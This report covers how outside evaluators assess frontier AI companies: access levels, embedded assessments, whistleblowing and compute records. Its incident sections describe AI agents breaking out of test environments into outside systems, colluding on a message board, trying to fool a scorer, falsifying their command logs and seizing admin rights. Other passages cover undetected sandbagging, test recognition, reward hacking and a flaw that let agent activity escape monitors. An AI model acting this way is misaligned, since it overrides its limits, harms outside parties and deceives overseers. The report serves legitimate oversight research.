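If nuclear inspectors get back into Iran's bombed sites, they can compare what they find with years of earlier measurements. Most outside evaluators of AI systems have no such baseline, because no company has ever given them deep access. They can usually send a model questions and read its answers, but they seldom see how the company trained the model or how staff use it internally.

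### What there is to inspect

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that a company adjusts during training. The company then adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Its own staff often use newer models than the public does, and they run many of them as agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing code with little supervision. An evaluator would want to inspect:

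- the weights, to find out what the model can do without its safeguards;
- the training data and training runs, to learn what the company rewarded the model for;
- the safeguards, to see whether they stop misuse;
- internal use, to see what the company's agents can reach and who monitors them;
- public deployment, to check that customers get the system the evaluator tested.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would add computing budgets, governance records and staff interviews. They warn against judging a whole company by one component. For example, a public model that refuses every dangerous request shows nothing about how well the company monitors its agents.

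*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to the model itself: black-box, grey-box and white-box. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model. An evaluator can have it without the others, for example by reading a company's training records without running the model.

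| Access | What the evaluator can do | Questions it can settle | Questions it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Does the model give dangerous help on the requests tried? | Would it do so on other requests? |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely is a rare answer? Is a text unusually familiar to the model? | How did the text become familiar? |
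| White-box | See all internals and train a copy further | Does a given round of extra training bring out a hidden ability? | Which data produced the weights? How does the company use the model? |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, logs and documents; question staff | Did the company run the tests it reported? Which agents does it monitor? | How would the model act in situations nobody recorded? Are the records complete? |

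### One question at four levels of access

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 90 percent on a public test. An evaluator wants to know whether the company trained the model on that test.

An evaluator with black-box access can check whether a company trained its model on published test questions by writing new ones in the same style and comparing the scores. Suppose the model gets 90 percent of 200 published questions right but only 70 percent of 200 new ones. If the two sets were equally hard for the model, chance would typically produce a gap of about 4 points, so it doesn't explain a gap of 20. But the new questions may be harder, or the model may have picked up the published ones from a website by accident. Equal scores wouldn't clear the company either, because training on thousands of close imitations could raise both.

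Grey-box access allows a stronger test if the published questions are in an arbitrary order. The evaluator can calculate the probability that the model gives to the published order and to 99 random shuffles. If the model was not trained on the file, all 100 orders are equally likely to rank first, so the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. That result is therefore good evidence that the file was in the training data, though not that anyone put it there on purpose. A company could escape detection by shuffling or rewording the questions before training.

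With white-box access, an evaluator can train a copy of the model on practice questions. If the copy's score on new questions jumps from 70 to 88 percent while its score on a published test stays at 90, the original model had probably been trained for the published test. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a score of 90 has little room to rise and the weights contain no list of the training documents.

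Outside-the-box access lets her search the training data for the questions, look up who added them and ask that person why. It is the only one of the four that can establish intent. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, since a text search misses reworded questions and the company may have handed over incomplete data. If the records contain no trace of the questions but the grey-box test still ranks their published order first, something is probably missing from the records.

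### What evaluators receive

Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Companies that grant more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that evaluators often get only black-box access, limited information that they often can't verify, and days instead of weeks to work. The evaluation organization Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

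*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes broader access, with trusted outside auditors typically having grey-box access and only independent researchers and users limited to black-box. Part of the difference is probably due to how the paper defines grey-box work, since its examples include reviewing a model's documentation, which requires no access to the model's internals.

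METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, gets more access than most AI evaluators. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received remote access to the final model and to a version without the usual safeguards, as well as the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published account. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

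Some evaluators have also had outside-the-box access without working inside the company. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Such access helps an evaluator judge a company's reasoning. But a company that supplies the documents and interviewees also controls what evidence reaches the evaluator, as a factory manager does when handing payroll records to an auditor.

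### Why black-box access is insufficient

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite a 2020 proposal to give auditors secure access to confidential information so that they could verify companies' claims. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for many rigorous audits, a paper that several of the current authors build on. The argument has four premises:

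1. Evaluators often have to rule out a danger, which is harder than finding one.
2. Tests cover a tiny share of the inputs a model will receive, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.
3. Access to a model's internals reveals failures that its answers alone do not.
4. Some dangers depend on the company's systems and practices, which no amount of questioning the model will reveal.

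The first premise limits the argument to evaluations that find no problem. An evaluator who gets usable weapon-making instructions from a model doesn't need access to its weights to report a problem.

If 1,000 random requests produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, since a model with that rate would get through 1,000 requests without a failure about 5 percent of the time. At a million requests a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. Another problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when told to, can deliberately do badly on tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. The finding does not show that the model does this unprompted.

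The evidence for the third premise is weaker. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 research in which evaluators with access to a model's internal state tested it more effectively than those who could only question it, but they don't estimate how many more failures this access would reveal across different models. They also cite a METR finding that monitors caught an average of 80 percent of misbehavior when they could read an agent's reasoning and 52 percent when they couldn't. But black-box evaluators sometimes receive that reasoning too, so the finding partly supports better black-box access.

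The fourth premise has the clearest support. In March 2026, a METR employee working with Anthropic's internal systems found that changing one setting made the company's software misclassify an agent's activity, so its monitors were much less likely to check that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an outsider who could only question Claude might never have found it.

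Black-box tests can establish that a model is dangerous, but they provide weak evidence that it is safe and almost none about what happens inside the company.

### Security, secrets and cost

Events in the summer of 2026 supported developers' concerns about security. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test at two outside testing partners. METR also disclosed two incidents in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators are attractive targets when they hold a model without safeguards or a list of ways around its filters.

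One proposal is an interface that lets evaluators run certain analyses on a model's internals without giving them the weights. Another is to have evaluators work at the company on its devices, where guards and activity logs can protect the material. More ambitious tools are still hard to use at scale. One example is the secure enclave, which is protected hardware on which neither side can see the other's secrets.

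Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators remember what they learn and may work for several companies. Even grey-box access can reveal them, since researchers have used output probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. The usual proposal is a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, like the one-year wait before certain senior US bank examiners can work for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator bound by this rule could be less of a risk than an employee who can join a rival immediately.

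Deep access also takes staff time and money. In one investigation at OpenAI, the evaluators' AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000 in computing credits. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden on companies, but they wouldn't solve the shortage of qualified evaluators.

Companies also worry about what evaluators might find, and a confidentiality agreement offers only limited protection. For example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that couldn't uncover wrongdoing would give no assurance.

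### Access withdrawn

Most of the limits described so far concern access that companies never granted. When a company withdraws access, it does so on a particular date, so outsiders can ask why, and evaluators still have their earlier results for comparison.

The clearest case began on July 23, 2026, when Anthropic started reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations. It found signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests and stopped all such evaluations the same day. A week later, it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside testing organization had left the internet connection open by mistake.

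Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, confirms that the company had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and had since resumed them. Outside evaluators therefore lost this access for at most 39 days. They also got it back on new terms. Anthropic asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

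- run the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default;
- have the model try to escape from the sandbox before the evaluation starts, under close human supervision;
- check that each task can actually be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it;
- tell the model what is off limits;
- monitor the model continuously and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

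A company with something to hide could also halt outside tests, so a halt can be a warning sign. This halt had a good reason, since the failure had occurred in an outside tester's environment. Anthropic disclosed the failure, and the new conditions address what went wrong. But they also give the company more say over the tests, because an evaluator who needs internet access must now work out with Anthropic whether dangerous runs can be detected and stopped.

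Governments can also cause evaluators to lose access. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its latest models amid what Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes as a government attempt to avert an AI hacking crisis. Earlier that month, the company had opened its Mythos model to more than 150 organizations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Most of these organizations were users rather than evaluators, but an evaluator who relied on the same access would also have lost it.

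Access can also end without a dispute. When a company retires an old model, outsiders can no longer repeat tests of it or check published results. Evaluators who depend on a company's free computing credits can lose access in a similar way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and finds that those that controlled the design of their tests, but not the computing power, data, funding or model access behind them, had at most partial independence.

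### Public weights, hidden training

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them gets white-box access that nobody can withdraw, and an evaluator can repeat a test on the same file years later. In the public test example, anyone could compare the shuffled orders or train a copy on practice questions, but they could search the training data only if the company published that too.

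When the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its v3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying documentation did not mention any safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the company may have run safety tests without reporting them, and that outsiders have no way to know. Outsiders could test the weights themselves, but the results wouldn't show what DeepSeek knew before the release.

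When a model's weights are public, users can easily remove the safeguards from their own copies. An evaluator therefore learns little about the risk of misuse from checking whether the original model refuses a request. She needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work in the company's offices, with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. They can examine live systems, read internal documents and talk to staff. Charnock and colleagues count METR's three weeks with Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026 as the first such assessment of a leading AI company.

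In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the infrastructure data. About 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own commands, which affected about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed. Evaluators working inside an AI company can therefore face falsified records, as supply chain auditors can, though in this case no manager had ordered the falsification.

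In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on September 12 by promising to give outsiders employee-like access too. Negotiations over the terms were difficult. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

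Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, the consultancy's AI business, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Factory audits lend some support to that concern, since auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid.

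The arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, is closer to what Amodei promised. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less, and those at the lowest of three planned tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

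OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table compares the main embedded assessments so far but omits Accenture and Goodfire, whose published terms are vaguer.

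| Company and date | Evaluators | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One METR employee, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Covered only some of the systems |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR and Redwood, six days | The Hugging Face attack | No queries to the model; incomplete transcripts |
| OpenAI, published October 2026 | One employee each from METR and Redwood, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Covered only monitoring |
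| Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six METR employees | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Apollo, six people, four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Transluce, six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about internal-only models |
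| OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's right to withhold information, choose interviewees and, in many cases, approve members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the criticism is based on published terms. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects as a first step but concludes they fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a main purpose of embedding evaluators.

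Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, object to the arrangement itself, warning that when evaluation takes place inside companies and on their terms, the industry could end up controlling its evaluators. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to avoid offending it. But if evaluators had stayed outside, Anthropic would have had to find the flaw in its monitoring by itself. In October, METR and Redwood reported that they had also found several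 previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during three weeks inside the company. Charnock and colleagues would keep evaluators inside the companies but give them stronger rights. Assessments would be continuous, evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and a company that refused a request for information would have to explain why.

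## Substitute evidence about AI systems

Only a few organizations have agreements to work inside AI companies, and those agreements exclude a lot. Customers, regulators and most researchers have to judge AI systems from what companies publish, what employees and users report, and external signs such as electricity use. These sources resemble the ones auditors use when they can't visit a factory, but an AI company holds more of the evidence than a factory does, because most records of its training runs and internal agents are on its own computers.

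| Evidence | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | The developer | It picks the tests and decides what to publish |
| Staff accounts | Employees, who depend on the developer | Fear, confidentiality agreements, a stake in the company |
| Flaw reports and incident databases | Users, researchers and journalists | Nobody knows how many failures go unreported |
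| Donated conversations and test accounts | Volunteers and researchers | Volunteers are not typical users |
| Chip and power records | Chip sellers, utilities, outside observers | They show capacity, not what it was used for |
| Saved logs and weights | The developer | It can select, withhold or delete them |

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the company argues for its view of how much danger remains. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, first discusses experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates, then covers tests for harmful goals. Critics can dispute each of these claims separately, which they couldn't do if the company only stated that the model is safe.

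Bad news in a company's report on its own AI system is fairly strong evidence, since the company has little reason to invent a failed test. Good news is weaker evidence, because readers can't tell which tests the company skipped or left out. They may not see the full argument either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows redactions to protect details such as training methods, and makes outside review of the reports an aim.

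METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the company that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible. METR read unredacted versions of both that report and the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For the Opus 4.6 review, it also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they hid anything that mattered to the conclusions.

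In May 2026, METR (2026) was more critical, finding that the section on catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reached the same verdict. An outside reviewer can evidently reject a company's argument and publish the rejection. But Anthropic built the case that METR reviewed and supplied most of the evidence for it. A handful of reviews of one company also can't show how often developers' reports are wrong.

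Anthropic is seldom required to have its reports reviewed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review is required only if a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested a review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. The August report covers events up to July 15, eight days before Anthropic began the transcript review that found its models had accessed outside computers without authorization.

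*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a reader of a system card can't tell whether a model scored well because it was trained on the same questions.

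The average fell partly because the scoring criteria changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria, and the index also covered some companies for the first time. Six companies that appeared in both years lost a combined 93 points, but Meta and Mistral accounted for 66 of them. Some information did disappear, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

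A high score also partly reflects effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that the index rates disclosure, not model quality. The index also does not establish that the disclosures are true.

### Staff and whistleblowers

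Employees may know about a test the company abandoned or a warning a manager ignored. An embedded evaluator can reach them through interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations and internal messages, all of which Charnock and colleagues include in their proposal. An outside assurer usually has to wait for someone to come forward.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers, has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

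Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and brief its officers and directors every quarter. Anonymity offers some protection, but the company still runs the channel. If only four people worked on a safety test, a useful description of what went wrong may identify the author.

SB 53's new whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, or employees outside safety roles who see something alarming. California's general whistleblower law covers more people, but it protects only reports of lawbreaking, and a developer can take serious risks without breaking any law.

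The European Union's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 where people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously and answer officials' follow-up questions. The EU's whistleblower rules have formally covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2, 2026. A channel run by a regulator avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but an employee outside Europe may get little protection from European law.

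People may also stay quiet for financial reasons. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose vested equity under their exit agreements if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Even without such an agreement, someone who owns shares may lose money by publicizing a serious failure, so shareholders are less likely to make accusations but more credible when they do. Former employees who have joined a competitor may instead have an incentive to publicize failures.

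Nobody has published how many reports these channels receive or how many prove correct. California's attorney general must publish anonymized yearly summaries starting in 2027. As in factories, an absence of reports will mean little unless employees trust the channels.

### Flaw reports and incident databases

A flaw report describes how a model or safeguard fails, ideally with the exact inputs and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Its advantage over a factory worker's complaint is that assurers with public access to the model can run the test themselves.

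Failing to reproduce a reported flaw doesn't prove the report wrong, because models can give different answers to the same request. If a flaw appears in 5 percent of attempts, someone who tries 20 times has about a 36 percent chance of never seeing it. The company may also have changed the model without telling anyone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) therefore recommends that investigators without internal access save the full exchange, the time and the model version. It also notes that outsiders have no established way to prove which version produced a response.

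Researchers who look for flaws may break a company's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established good practice. Without such protection, the people best able to find flaws may not look for them, or may not report what they find.

An incident database collects cases in which AI has caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public one, relies heavily on news coverage. It can show that a kind of failure has happened and help investigators find similar cases, but it can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out harmful answers that nobody noticed and the millions of harmless ones. Public accounts of incidents involving agents usually lack the agent's reasoning and activity logs, which are often needed to find the cause.

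SB 53 fills part of this gap by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the office. But a developer can report only what its own monitoring has detected, so a company that monitors its agents poorly may report the fewest incidents.

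Outside testers can look for failures without waiting for an incident. The safety company Gray Swan has launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it funds these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates, though an Nvidia model did worst in another of Gray Swan's tests.

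### Donated data and test accounts

Researchers who study social media have already had to work around closed systems. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers turned more to data donated by users, who install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them, or request their own data under European privacy law and pass it on. Researchers also create test accounts with different ages or interests and compare what the platform shows each one.

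Platforms can obstruct this work even though they don't supply the data. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads from volunteers' browsers. The company cited users' privacy. The volunteers had agreed to take part, but advertisers and other people whose material appeared on the volunteers' screens had not.

The same methods work for chatbots. The WildChat project gathered a million conversations by giving free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their chats. Donated conversations show how a model behaves with real users, which is hard to imitate in a test. But people who know researchers will read their chats may leave out medical problems or plans they are ashamed of, so a sample of volunteers could contain hardly any of the conversations in which a chatbot does the most harm.

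A researcher with a test account can ask a chatbot anything. Someone who registers as a 13-year-old, for example, can check whether it gives advice on hiding an eating disorder. If it does so in 30 of 100 conversations, the safeguard is unreliable, but this doesn't mean that 30 percent of teenagers' conversations include such advice. To estimate that share, the researcher would need to know how often real teenagers ask such questions, and only the company has that information.

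Since October 2025, researchers have had a legal route to some of this internal data. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can approve a researcher and order a very large online platform or search engine to provide non-public data for research on systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission designates these services because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot isn't covered merely because it is popular. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, but it gives independent researchers no equivalent right.

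### What computing records show about training

An outsider who knows how many chips a company has can estimate how large a model it could have trained. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is

C = N × R × U × T

where *N* is the number of chips, *R* is each chip's maximum speed, *U* is the share of that speed it achieves, and *T* is the time in seconds.

Suppose a data center has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts in total. Each can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. If they achieve 40 percent of that for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is above the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10<sup>26</sup> at which SB 53 starts to apply. If 80 percent of the chips were serving customers instead, electricity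 bills would look much the same, but the training total would be only 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below both thresholds.

Such records are better at ruling out a training run than at proving one. Even at full speed for all 90 days, these chips would perform fewer than 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so they couldn't have trained a model above California's threshold. That conclusion could be wrong if the company also used a second site, trained for longer, or used less precise arithmetic, which can roughly double the chips' maximum speed.

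Auditors can also use computing records to test a company's claims. Wan and colleagues note that in 2024, AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. Under the assumptions above, that much computing would take about 417,000 kilowatt-hours. The reported range is 1.4 to 1.8 times as high, which older chips or lower efficiency could explain, so the two claims are roughly compatible. If the company had reported a tenth of the energy, at least one figure would probably have been wrong. But both figures came from AI21, so their agreement can't replace a meter reading from the utility.

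Inspectors can't tell from a company's chips or power use what data it used or whether it skipped a safety test. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training through the chips, which would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. An inspector could later ask the company for its training records, repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether the result matched the saved fingerprint. Someone would have to set this system up in advance, because it would need the company's help and changes to the chips' software.

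### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, investigators from METR and Redwood Research tried to reconstruct events from the records. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13. The parties agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what their instructions were, what order events happened in, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence in unusual detail.

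OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way could make the agents look more committed to the attack than they were, because agents that stayed out of it would leave fewer such signs. METR raised questions about the data, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main unauthorized message board. Some of these were also in the earlier set. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit.

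To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one, much as a factory auditor might search production records for 100 finished shirts. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing. This check would have exposed a large gap in the transcripts, but it couldn't detect agents that communicated only by other means. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

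METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95 percent were copies of an internal research model and 5 percent were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

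The investigators were open about what they couldn't establish:

- The falsified commands they found were all small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out others that had been hidden better.
- OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but couldn't exclude it.
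- One of the AI agents that helped with the analysis missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expected that other errors had gone unnoticed.
- The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behavior, whether the agents would have done worse things, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

The AI analysts were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and it couldn't rule out that they had lied. A factory auditor would have a similar problem if the only interpreter were a colleague of the people under investigation. METR used them anyway because humans couldn't have read the material in six days, but another company's model could at least have repeated part of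 the analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that, while drafting, it had thought about the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stood by its findings.

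OpenAI's report gives a similar timeline. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main activity began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. The agreement between the two reports adds little evidence, because both used OpenAI's records and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work. Hugging Face's account is better corroboration, because the company would have known from its own systems when it cut off the agents. It reported doing so on July 13, which matches the transcripts.

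METR's report gives outsiders more to examine than OpenAI's. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* notes that OpenAI's report contains essentially no direct quotations of the models' reasoning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that an investigation that also traced the behavior to particular training runs and tested the planned remedies could take weeks or months.

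### How far the comparison with factories goes

As informants, AI company employees, like factory workers, see things that outsiders can't and depend on the organization they might expose. An experienced AI researcher can usually find another job more easily than a garment worker in Karachi. But the researcher may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and non-specialists may find it hard to check what she knows.

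A model may behave better during a test without being coached, because something in the test looks artificial. A surprise visit can keep a factory manager from coaching workers before an audit, but it doesn't solve this problem, since the cue is in the test itself.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by lying or secretly breaking a rule. Across a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

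Newer models made the problem worse. When Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 58 percent of scenarios, compared with 22 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo had seen so much of this behavior in preliminary testing that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The audit firms that left Xinjiang had been in a similar position, since the results of further interviews would have provided little evidence.

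Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 58 percent of tests, 1,000 tests will produce about 42 failures, and an evaluator will estimate a failure rate of 4.2 percent. If it recognizes 99 percent, there will be about one failure, and the model will look a hundred times safer than it is. The share of tests in which a model mentions that it might be in a test may underestimate the share it recognizes, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

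Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on donated conversations. If they have access to a model's internals, they can also try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 and found that misbehavior increased somewhat in some tests. Factory auditors have no comparable way to suppress a worker's awareness that she is being interviewed.

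Asking a model about itself is less useful. A model's denial that it has hidden goals may be a product of training, and a model with hidden goals could give the same denial. Models also have no reliable memory of their training. Even a model's explanation of an answer it has just given can be incomplete. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where models had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent.

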